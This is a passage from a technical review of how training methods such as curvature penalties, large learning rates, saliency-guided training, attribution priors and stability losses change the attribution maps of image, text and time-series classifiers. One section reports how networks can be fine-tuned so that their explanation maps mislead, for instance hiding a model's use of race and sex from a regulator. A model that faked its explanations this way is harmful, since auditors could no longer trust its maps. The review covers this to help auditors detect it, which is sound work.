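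The prediction was tested on CIFAR-10 by adding noise of 2.5% of the pixel range to each image and correlating the attribution maps from before and after. Weight decay, Softplus and a direct penalty on curvature each made the maps more stable. Moderate settings kept accuracy about the same, but heavy weight decay, a Softplus β below 5 or a strong curvature penalty lowered it. With all three combined, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for input gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients.

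Without any change in training, two other attribution methods were more stable than these improved input gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, reached 0.78. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, reached 0.91. But a map can also be stable because it hardly depends on the network. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) tested both methods on time series, using a different version of LRP, and found that the maps often stayed similar after they replaced the network's weights with random ones.

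### Low-curvature networks

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) divides the curvature by the length of the gradient to distinguish real smoothness from a gradient that is merely smaller. A small input change of length r then changes the gradient, relative to its length, by at most about r times this normalised curvature.

Their networks use a Softplus shifted to pass through zero, with a β that each layer learns, because plain Softplus outputs (ln 2)/β at zero, which is very large when β is small. They also rescale the weights so that no convolution can increase the norm of its input, and limit how much batch normalisation, a layer that standardises intermediate results, can amplify its input. The training loss penalises β and this amplification. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in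 100 classes, averaged over two runs.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
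| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

The results support the claim that curvature can be greatly reduced without losing accuracy, but they give weaker support for the special layers. Softplus with weight decay, the recipe of Dombrowski and colleagues, reached the same curvature in less time. The special layers were useful together with a gradient penalty, but no network in the comparison combined the penalty with plain Softplus, so it is unclear whether the layers were needed.

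Srinivas and colleagues also measured the gradient's relative change under random noise. This change was about ten times smaller for the combined method than for ordinary training, which is close to the ratio expected from the curvature figures. The researchers did not test faithfulness or attention layers.

Lower curvature alone did little for robustness. Under an attack with an L2 norm of 0.1, accuracy was 37.6% for the ordinary network, 39.7% for the low-curvature network and 63.4% for the version with a gradient penalty. A network with more stable gradients can therefore still be vulnerable to attack. Lower curvature doesn't guarantee better-placed attribution scores either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on BlockMNIST, a smooth activation barely reduced leakage and a curvature penalty increased it.

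### Why a large learning rate might help

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) argue that a large learning rate lowers input curvature without adding a penalty term or changing the architecture.

Suppose the loss depends on one weight θ as ½hθ², where h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηh)θ, which is closer to the minimum only if h is below 2/η. Training can therefore settle where h is below 400 if η = 0.005, but only where h is below 4 if η = 0.5. A large learning rate thus steers training towards flat regions, most strongly near the edge of stability, just below the rate at which training diverges.

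This is flatness with respect to the weights, but attribution maps depend on the inputs. The two are related because each layer multiplies its input by its weights, so a small change in the weights can have much the same effect as a small change in the input. Earlier work had proved that

c × average of ‖∇ₓz‖² ≤ average of ‖∇_θ z‖²,

where z is the network's output, θ stands for all the weights and c depends on the sizes of the weights and intermediate results. Combining this with the limit of 2/η gives an input curvature of at most about 2/(cη).

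The argument assumes that training is close to convergence at a stable minimum, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that c does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues confirmed the assumption about c on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. They warn that the relationship may fail early in training or with adaptive optimisers.

There is also a gap between the theory and what they measured. For two classes, a logit z with gradient g and second-derivative matrix H, and a probability p for the correct class, the second derivatives of the loss are

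p(1 − p)ggᵀ − (1 − p)H.

The theory bounds the term with ggᵀ and treats the term with H as negligible, partly because p is near 1 after training. But both terms contain the factor 1 − p, so a p near 1 shrinks them both. The ggᵀ term also changes only the brightness of the map, while H changes its pattern. With more classes, the ggᵀ term can affect the pattern too, and other studies have found that it dominates the largest curvatures. Even so, the main support for large learning rates comes from the experiments.

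### Seven ways of training compared

The sensitivity measure in those experiments ignores a map's overall brightness. An attack searches for the small change to each image that rotates its map the most, with a slight penalty for changing the network's output. The sensitivity is 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the old and new maps. It is 0 for an unchanged map and 2 for a reversed one.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 transformer on ImageNette in seven ways. They stopped training at a set training loss so that the networks fitted the data about equally well. One of the methods, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights, much as adversarial training does for inputs. The sensitivity values are for input gradients, averaged over 500 images.

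| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
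| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Raising the learning rate of the ResNet-50 from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the typical worst-case turn of the map from about 36° to 6° and improved accuracy by six points. Training with the gradient penalty did about as well but took roughly four times as long. For the transformer, a high rate in every layer made training unstable, so the final layer used a rate ten times lower.

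Much of the gain may come from comparison with a poorly trained baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues deliberately chose a low learning rate for the baseline so that all the other methods would train without diverging. The resulting ResNet-50 classified 77% of images correctly, whereas the ordinary networks of Bhusal and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues reached 96% and 89% on the same dataset. Srinivas and colleagues started training at a rate of 0.1, twenty times the rate used for this baseline. A network trained with a well-chosen learning rate may already have much of the benefit.

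Softplus also reduced sensitivity more than a high learning rate did on smaller images. On STL-10, sensitivity fell from 0.27 to 0.15 with Softplus and 0.16 with a high learning rate. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.35 to 0.08 with Softplus and 0.24 with a high learning rate, while the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. Softplus was thus the most consistent of the options that need little extra computation for convolutional networks, though it lowered accuracy on ImageNette by two points.

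Mehrpanah and colleagues report that weight decay influenced curvature far less than the learning rate did, and they left weight decay out of the main experiments. A high learning rate helped less under random noise than under attack, with sensitivity to noise falling from 0.23 to 0.15 for the ResNet-50. Sharpness-aware minimisation did equally well under random noise.

All these networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, so the results may not hold for large pretrained models. Low sensitivity also does not indicate that a map is faithful. Swapping the activation after training gave the ResNet-50 a perfectly stable map, but the network's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

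### Why attention maps did not become more stable

Many maps for transformers show attention weights instead of gradients. Each image patch gathers information from the other patches in proportion to these weights, which a softmax normalises to add up to 1. The stability of the weights depends more on their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, than on curvature.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in attention weights shrinks as the lowest attainable entropy rises. With two patches, for example, weights that must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 can each change by at most 0.2, while unrestricted weights can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1). High learning rates lower the entropy, which makes the attention more concentrated but also lets it change more. Low entropy therefore permits unstable maps, though they don't show that it causes them.

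In the experiments, a high learning rate left the sensitivity of the final layer's attention map at 0.14. For attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers, it raised sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.35. The gradient penalty raised rollout sensitivity to 0.30. Both methods therefore made rollout maps less steady, even though they made gradients steadier.

To test whether normalisation was responsible, the researchers replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. With this attention, a high learning rate lowered sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.33 for the final layer and from 0.29 to 0.17 for rollout, but raised it from 0.73 to 1.01 for a method that combines attention with gradients. Even with the high learning rate, the final-layer map was less stable than with softmax attention and a low learning rate. The improvement appeared with only one of the activation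 functions they tried, GELU. Normalisation may be part of the problem, but removing it is not yet a practical remedy.

### Dropout and weight decay in time-series models

The studies above focused mainly on stability. Löffler and colleagues tested whether regularisation affects faithfulness, using a convolutional network on three time-series datasets. They varied the strength of dropout and of L1 and L2 weight penalties, with two random starts per setting, and pooled the results of nine attribution methods.

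The deletion test had two versions. One replaces the highest-scoring individual time points, up to 20% of the series, with average values and tracks the network's confidence. The other replaces a continuous stretch around the highest-scoring point and records the drop in confidence.

Networks with similar accuracy got very different scores. On the FordA dataset, accuracies were within about 1% of each other, apart from one network whose L1 penalty was so strong that it learned nothing. On all three datasets, a little dropout gave better results than L1 or L2 when individual points were removed. When a stretch of points was removed, L1 improved the scores on all three datasets and L2 on two. Löffler and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern, because dropout should make a network rely on many features and an L1 penalty should make it rely on a few.

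But that explanation is more about the networks than their maps. If a network relies on one short stretch of the series, removing it will cause a large drop in confidence, so any map that highlights it will score well, whereas even a perfect map will produce only a small drop for a network that relies on many parts of the series. A fairer comparison would subtract the score of a random map for each network. Random maps did fairly well in a related experiment, which Löffler and colleagues take as a sign that the faithfulness scores aren't entirely reliable.

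The study shows that accuracy is a poor predictor of how a network will do on these tests, but it doesn't show which regulariser gives the most faithful maps. On the artificial protein tasks, dropout lowered the precision of input gradients and weight decay raised it slightly, so those results don't identify one either.

### The loss used for the final layer

Developers often take a pretrained network, freeze its weights and train only a new final layer, called a probe. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Probe* that the loss used to train this one layer can change the attribution maps dramatically.

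The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between logits. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for logit z, and adds up the losses. If there are two classes and the first is correct, logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) both give a cross-entropy of 0.13, but their binary cross-entropies are 0.82 and 3.06. The second pair has a higher binary loss because that loss penalises the evidence for the wrong class, even when the correct class's logit rises by the same amount.

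With cross-entropy, adding the same vector to every class's weights in the final layer changes no prediction. Gairola and colleagues built two probes that differ only in this way and tested them on a grid of pictures from different classes. They measured the share of positive attribution scores that fell on the picture of the target class. For LRP maps, this share was 65.7% with one probe and 11.9% with the other.

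This is the same kind of freedom as in the simple DNA model, and training doesn't remove it. The errors p − y add up to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the class weights.

Switching to the binary loss raised the localisation of LRP maps for all four ResNet-50 networks that had been pretrained without class labels:

| Pretraining method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
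|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

In the transformers tested, accuracy changed little, by between −1.2 and +0.4 points, and localisation also improved, by 0.4 to 15.7 points. For Grad-CAM and for the input gradient multiplied by the input, however, the benefit was consistent only in B-cos networks, an architecture designed to be interpretable.

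The finding that the final layer matters is convincing, because the rest of the network was identical. It is less clear whether the new maps are more faithful. Gairola and colleagues also found that predictions were steadier when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, but this compares two classifiers that may react differently to missing pixels. Their two equivalent probes also showed that localisation can change by 54 points without any change in the predictions.

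People who want to know why a network chose one class over another can explain the difference between the two classes' logits instead of training a new layer. Any shift common to all the logits cancels out in the difference.

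## Masking inputs and penalising the map itself

The methods described so far improve attribution maps as a by-product. Other methods use the map during training, either to choose which parts of an example to alter or to penalise the map directly in the loss. A direct penalty gives developers close control over a map's sparsity, smoothness or stability, but a network can learn to produce a better-looking map while making its decisions in much the same way as before.

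### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the idea that features with low scores should not affect the output. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input X and rank the features by it.
2. Make a masked copy X̃ by replacing the k lowest-ranked features. In images and time series, random values from the feature's usual range take their place. In text, the previous high-ranked word replaces each low-ranked one.
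3. Run X and X̃ through the network.
4. Update the weights to reduce

L(f(X), y) + λ D_KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which measures how far the class probabilities Q for the masked input are from the probabilities P for the original. The divergence is 0.01 if masking changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15), and 0.23 if it changes them to (0.6, 0.4). Ismail and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout.

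For two classes and a small change Δ in the logit, the divergence is about ½p(1 − p)Δ². Training with noise produces a penalty of the same form, but in saliency guided training only the masked features contribute to Δ, so it acts roughly like noise that spares the high-scoring features. The comparison is loose because replacing half of a photograph is not a small change. Feedback is also a risk, because a feature that happens to have a low gradient early in training is more likely to be masked, which lowers its gradient further.

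The formula in the paper ranks signed gradients, so it would mask a pixel with a derivative of −5 before one with a derivative of 0.1. This conflicts with the paper's statement that gradients near zero indicate uninformative features. Anyone reproducing the method has to decide whether to rank absolute values instead.

Saliency guided training also takes longer than ordinary training and needs about twice the memory. On CIFAR-10, it took 155 minutes (about 124 epochs of 75 seconds), compared with 47 minutes for ordinary training (about 118 epochs of 24 seconds).

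### Results on images, text and time series

Accuracy hardly changed on the three image and three text datasets:

| Data | Share of features masked | Ordinary training | Saliency guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Birds, 260 species | 50% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Movie reviews | 60% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| FEVER (checking claims against a text) | 80% | 72.3% | 72.6% |
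| e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 70% | 90.3% | 90.7% |

The maps for images had more scores close to zero and highlighted the object more than the background. Ismail and colleagues ran a deletion test only on MNIST, where they could replace pixels with the black of the background. The area under the accuracy curve for input gradients fell from 3,360 to 1,818, which indicates that the top-ranked pixels mattered more. Applying the method to a network after ordinary training gave 2,259. As in Löffler and colleagues' deletion tests, part of the improvement may arise only because the network relies on fewer features.

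The text experiments measured how much the predicted class's probability fell when the top-ranked words were removed (comprehensiveness, higher is better) and when only those words were kept (sufficiency, lower is better). On movie reviews, comprehensiveness for input gradients rose from 0.200 to 0.240 and sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. Random words scored 0.056 and 0.294, so the rankings were clearly informative. Some of the gain in sufficiency may come from training the network on reviews without their low-ranked words.

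The other two text datasets offer much weaker support. On e-SNLI, sufficiency improved from 0.420 to 0.387, but random words scored 0.366, better than the top-ranked words from either network. On FEVER, random words again had the best sufficiency. Comprehensiveness rose only from 0.007 to 0.008, so removing the top-ranked words barely affected either network.

For the time-series experiments, Ismail and colleagues made ten artificial datasets with 50 features at 50 time steps. They marked the class by shifting the values of some features at some steps, so they knew which values a map should highlight. All the networks reached 99–100% accuracy. The table shows how precisely the maps picked out the shifted values, averaged over the ten datasets, minus the score of a random map. An LSTM reads the series one step at a time, and a temporal convolutional network applies filters along it.

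| Network | Input gradient: ordinary | Input gradient: guided | Integrated gradients: ordinary | Integrated gradients: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with attention to its inputs | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

Two of the four networks improved with both attribution methods. The transformer got slightly worse with both, and the plain LSTM stayed below chance. Integrated gradients on an ordinary network again beat input gradients on the retrained one in every case. In a separate test, LSTM maps were biased towards late time steps after ordinary training but not after saliency guided training.

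### A later comparison, and the opposite approach

Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reran saliency guided training on other images and found much larger effects on accuracy, some positive and some negative. They compared it with their own method, SGDrop (saliency-guided dropout), which hides the most important features instead of the least important.

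Early in ordinary training, Grad-CAM maps covered most of the object, but as training went on they shrank to small details and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. This observation motivated SGDrop, which scores every unit in the last feature maps by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct class's score and setting negative results to zero. It then switches off the top 1% of units and trains the network to classify the image without them. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the scores, which makes training more stable. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

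| Dataset | VGG-16: ordinary | VGG-16: guided | VGG-16: SGDrop | ResNet-50: ordinary | ResNet-50: guided | ResNet-50: SGDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 67.2% | 62.7% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 43.7% | 38.0% | 59.6% | 45.8% | 45.6% | 53.6% |
| RSICD (aerial scenes) | 55.6% | 54.5% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 71.8% | 71.1% |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 59.3% | 67.5% | 84.6% | 78.3% | 83.7% | 82.8% |

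Bertoin and colleagues found that saliency guided training changed accuracy by between −5.6 and +8.2 points, so the stable accuracy that Ismail and colleagues reported doesn't hold everywhere. Bertoin and colleagues did not report the quality of the resulting maps.

SGDrop's gains partly reflect weak baselines, because these networks were trained on small datasets without the usual cropping and flipping. On ImageNet with that augmentation, SGDrop raised the accuracy of VGG-16 from 63.6% to 67.0%, while ResNet-50 went from 74.2% to 73.9%. The method is also sensitive to the share of units it drops. VGG-16 failed to learn when that share was fixed at 7.5% or more, but trained well when it rose gradually from 1% to 10%.

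On ImageNet, the area where VGG-16's map exceeded half its maximum grew from 1% to 14% of the image. The share of images in which a box around that area matched the annotated object rose from 32% to 83%. This measure favours wide maps. If a network recognises a bird by its head, a correct map covers only the head and counts as a miss.

Even so, besides widening the map, SGDrop raised the share of active units in the last convolutional layer from 9% to 58% and made the network more accurate. A sparser map is not always better, because if a network uses the whole bird, its map should cover the whole bird. *CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022) also uses attribution maps mainly to improve accuracy. It raises or lowers the values of the highest- or lowest-scoring features in half of the training examples, and reached 71% accuracy on MNIST with 30 training images.

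### Attribution priors and expected gradients

Saliency guided training and SGDrop use the map to choose what to hide, but their losses depend on the network's outputs. An attribution prior penalises the map directly. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the objective as

L + λ Ω(Φ),

where Φ is the map and Ω is any differentiable penalty on it. An earlier method by Ross and co-workers penalised gradients at features that people had marked as irrelevant. Erion and colleagues wanted penalties that need no such annotations and only describe how scores should relate to one another.

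They also wanted to avoid penalising plain gradients, which can be zero at a feature that matters. Integrated gradients would solve that problem, but it takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map, too many to repeat at every training step. Their alternative, expected gradients, is

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training data.

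Take the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with baselines of 0 and 1 equally likely. From 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. A single draw multiplies the slope by the distance of 2, so it gives 2 or 0, and the average is 1. From 1, every draw gives 0. The expected gradient is therefore 0.5, which equals the output, 1, minus the average baseline output, 0.5.

Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough for training on images, which adds one gradient calculation per step. They suggest that this works because errors average out over many steps. However, a penalty on single draws also depends on how much the draws vary, because the average of absolute values is not the same as the absolute value of the average.

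### Smoothness, sparsity and a feature graph

The smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels' scores:

Ω = Σ |φ(i+1, j) − φ(i, j)| + |φ(i, j+1) − φ(i, j)|.

Erion and colleagues first divide each map by its standard deviation. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking all its scores without changing any prediction. On CIFAR-10, they looked for the smoothest maps that kept accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. Accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, but under heavy random noise the network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. A milder penalty kept accuracy at 92.5% and gave only a modest gain in robustness. The researchers judged the maps by eye. Deletion tests would need careful interpretation, since Song and colleagues showed that blurring alone can improve ROAR and ROAD scores. The Fourier attribution prior applies a related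 idea to DNA, discouraging scores that fluctuate rapidly along the sequence.

The sparsity penalty is −2 times the Gini index, written in a form that training can differentiate:

Ω = −Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (n Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ),

where φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute score of feature i over all examples and n is the number of features. For scores of (1, 2, 3, 4), the differences add up to 20 and the penalty is −20/40 = −0.5, which matches the index of 0.25 calculated earlier. Because it uses averages over examples, the penalty favours a network that relies on the same few features every time. It does not require each individual map to be sparse.

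Erion and colleagues tested a Gini penalty on expected gradients using health records, predicting whether patients would survive ten years from 118 features. They trained on only 100 patients and repeated the experiment with 200 random samples. Networks with the penalty were sparser and more accurate on new patients than networks with an L1 penalty on the weights or the gradients. Applying the Gini penalty to ordinary gradients instead gave some sparsity but no advantage in accuracy.

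The graph penalty is Σ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the known connection between genes i and j. It pushes related genes towards similar scores. When models were trained to predict how leukaemia cells respond to drugs from their gene activity, the penalty significantly improved predictions for new patients over ten training runs (p = 0.002). With the graph's connections placed at random, predictions were not significantly better than without a penalty (p = 0.23).

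This control shows that the biological information mattered, not just the extra regularisation, which makes the graph result the most convincing of the three. The top-ranked genes also matched many more known pathways, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty is designed to spread scores among related genes. An ordinary network may use one gene from a group whose members vary together, and a map that highlights only that gene would then be correct.

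### Losses that keep the map stable

Another group of losses aims to stop small changes to an image from altering the map. *Robust Attribution Regularization* measures the effect of a change from x to x′ by integrated gradients of the loss along the path between them. One of its two objectives, IG-NORM, is

L(x) + λ max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

with x′ within ε of x. The other, IG-SUM-NORM, searches for the x′ that maximises L(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ and trains on that value.

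The paper derives two earlier methods from these objectives. Replacing the sum of the scores' absolute values with their plain sum and setting λ = 1 gives, by completeness, L(x) + max [L(x′) − L(x)] = max L(x′), which is adversarial training. Approximating the integral by the gradient at x alone gives an input-gradient penalty. The absolute values make the new objectives stricter. If one pixel's score is 3 and another's is −3, the sum is 0 and adversarial training adds no penalty, whereas the sum of absolute values is 6.

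*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) adds two penalties. The first makes the correct class's map concentrated and the map of the most likely wrong class close to uniform. The second penalises changes in the pixel scores. If a pixel's score A changes by ΔA, the penalty is |ΔA| when the change opposes the sign of A and |A × ΔA| when it reinforces it. For a pixel with a score of 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 for a change of −0.2 and 0.1 for a change of +0.2.

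The table compares the methods under an attack that searches for a small change to disrupt the map without changing the prediction. Overlap is the share of top-ranked pixels that remain at the top after the attack, and rank correlation compares the whole ranking before and after.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39% | 0.46 |
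| | Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46% | 0.63 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72% | 0.67 |
| | Sarkar and colleagues | 85.5% | 71.6% | 82% | 0.72 |
| Flowers | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8% | 0.50 |
| | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 56% | 0.78 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66% | 0.80 |
| | Sarkar and colleagues | 83.1% | 51.5% | 70% | 0.81 |

On the flower photographs, adversarial training provided most of the gain in stability. On Fashion MNIST, the losses designed for maps changed the overlap greatly, with almost no further loss of accuracy. The flower percentages are consistent with a test set of 136 images, so the gap in clean accuracy between the last two rows would be a single image.

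These results concern only stability. *Robust Attribution Regularization* cautions that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct, though it argues that nobody can trust a model whose attributions are brittle. Sarkar and colleagues checked quality by comparing their maps with those of an ordinary network. On the flowers, the correlation was 0.90, against 0.72 for adversarial training. This standard is doubtful, since a faithful map of a retrained network may well differ from the ordinary network's map. They also asked ten people which of three maps was truest to the object, and seven chose the Sarkar map for the flowers and four for MNIST.

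Forcing the wrong class's map to be uniform may even do harm. If a network assigns some probability to a T-shirt being a dress, the evidence may well lie in one place, such as the hem. A uniform map would then be faithful only if the network stopped using the hem.

### Matching guided backpropagation

Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, use the cleaner-looking map from guided backpropagation as a target. Their loss is

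L + λ E(δ, δ_G),

where δ is the ordinary input gradient, δ_G is the guided one, and E is the cosine similarity between them with its sign reversed. Training treats δ_G as a fixed target at each step and adjusts the network to bring δ closer to it. A step takes five passes through the network instead of two.

Guided backpropagation is a questionable target. For the output ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation discards the negative value and gives (1, 0), which hides the evidence against the class. To match that result, the network would have to stop using x₂. Guided backpropagation also did badly in Löffler and colleagues' test with random weights.

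On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.9% for a ResNet-18 and rose from 59.4% to 62.4% for MobileNet-V2, a compact network. Torres Figueroa and colleagues kept only the highlighted parts of each image and measured how much confidence dropped. For Grad-CAM, the average drop improved from 30.2% to 28.1% in the ResNet and from 44.6% to 40.9% in MobileNet. Insertion scores improved slightly in both networks, while deletion scores mostly got slightly worse.

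The effect in the ResNet may be partly chance. As λ varied from 0.001 to 10, the average loss of confidence moved between 28.1% and 30.5% with no clear trend, and the main results are for the λ that scored best. The improvement also appeared with Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, so if it is real, the network's internal activations changed and not only its gradients.

### A chosen map with nearly the same accuracy

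Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, present the most serious objection to all direct penalties on maps. They fine-tuned three standard ImageNet networks with the usual loss plus λ times a penalty on the map. This has exactly the form of an attribution prior, but their aim was to make the maps wrong. They used four kinds of penalty:

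- The map highlights a fixed region, such as the border, whatever the image shows.
- The pixels that originally scored highest get low scores.
- The centre of the map moves as far as possible from its original position.
- In pictures containing an elephant and a fire engine, the maps for the two classes swap places.

The manipulation lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, or one point when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top five. It worked on validation images that the networks had not trained on. Fooling one attribution method often fooled others too, including Grad-CAM, which had passed earlier tests designed to detect maps that do not depend on the network.

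Heo and colleagues also describe a network that predicts people's income and whose map gives high scores to race and sex. Fine-tuning removed those scores and left accuracy essentially the same. A regulator who relied on the map would conclude that the network was fair. Anders and colleagues (2020) likewise argued that a model can be altered to produce a chosen explanation while its predictions stay almost the same.

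Similar accuracy does not prove that the decisions stayed the same. Two networks with accuracies of 76% and 74% could in principle disagree on half of all images. The income network might have stopped using race and sex, if other features carried the same information. The map alone cannot show whether it did, but an auditor could test this by changing those two entries in people's records and checking whether the predicted income changes.

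Srinivas and Fleuret made the point in its purest form in 2021. Add any function g(x) to every logit:

e^(z_k + g) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + g) = e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

∇(z_k + g) = ∇z_k + ∇g

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^g cancels in the softmax, but it adds ∇g to every logit's gradient map. If g(x) = c·x, where c is a picture of a cat, the cat appears in the map of every class for every image.

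A similar trick works on Grad-CAM. If one feature map were active only along the border and added the same amount to every logit, Grad-CAM would highlight the border for every class, even though the border doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

Explaining the difference between two logits removes the shift, as it does for the final-layer probes. Explaining the logarithm of a class's probability also removes it. The shift does not change the gradient of the loss, so it cannot improve the objectives in *Robust Attribution Regularization* or the guided-backpropagation loss. Saliency guided training penalises a difference between probabilities, which the shift does not change either, but the shift could still alter the ranking used to choose what to mask.

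Using differences between logits solves only part of the problem. Suppose the second of two features is always zero in the data and the difference between two logits is x₁, so its gradient is (1, 0). Changing the difference to x₁ + x₂ alters no prediction on the data, but the gradient becomes (1, 1). A smoothness penalty on gradients would reward this change because the two values are now equal. Expected gradients would still give the second feature a score of zero, because x₂ and all its baseline values are zero. This may be one reason why Erion and colleagues had more success with penalties on expected gradients than on plain gradients. Expected gradients only partly avoid the problem for photographs, since a straight line between two photographs passes through blends that never occur in the data.

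### Telling a real change from a cosmetic one

If retraining has darkened the background in the maps, the network should also depend less on the background. The most direct test is to replace the backgrounds of photographs with other real backgrounds, so that the images stay plausible, and count how often the network's predictions change before and after retraining. If they change as often after retraining as before, the map has improved but the network still depends on the background as much as it did.

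Using a different attribution method is a weaker check, because Heo and colleagues found that manipulation carries over from one method to another. The check is more convincing if the second method alters the input than if it, like the first, relies on gradients. Robust accuracy shows that the network has changed, but not that its attribution scores are in the right places. The table gives the evidence on both questions.

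| Training method | Evidence that the network changed | Evidence about where the scores lie |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency guided training | Removing top-ranked pixels or words had more effect | Known answers in time series, with gains for two of four networks |
| Smoothness prior | Higher accuracy under noise | Visual comparison |
| Graph prior | Better predictions with the real graph but not a random one | Agreement with known gene pathways |
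| Stability losses | Much higher robust accuracy than after ordinary training | Ten people's choices and similarity to ordinary maps |
| Guided-backpropagation matching | Small gains with Score-CAM | Insertion slightly better, deletion mostly slightly worse |
| SGDrop | More active units and often higher accuracy | Agreement with annotated boxes and human explanations |

Most of these methods did change the network, so the objection does not show that their maps are merely cosmetic. There is much less evidence that the new maps are faithful, and only the time-series experiments had a known answer to check the maps against.

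To check whether a faithfulness test can detect the problem, a researcher can train one network with the intended penalty and a decoy with a penalty like Heo and colleagues', which pulls the map towards the image border. If the decoy scores as well as the first network, a good score on that test is no evidence that the map is right.

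## Mixing training images

Saliency guided training and SGDrop hide parts of one training example at a time. Mixed-sample augmentation combines several examples into one, and usually combines their labels too. Engineers use it because it makes image classifiers more accurate with little extra computation, and some of its inventors argue that it also makes networks rely on more of the object. Direct measurements suggest that mixing worsens attribution maps more often than it improves them, but these measurements are hard to interpret.

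### What each method does to the image and the label

Mixup blends two photographs pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B

y = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If A shows a dog, B shows a cat and λ is 0.6, every pixel is 60% dog picture and 40% cat picture, and the label is 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

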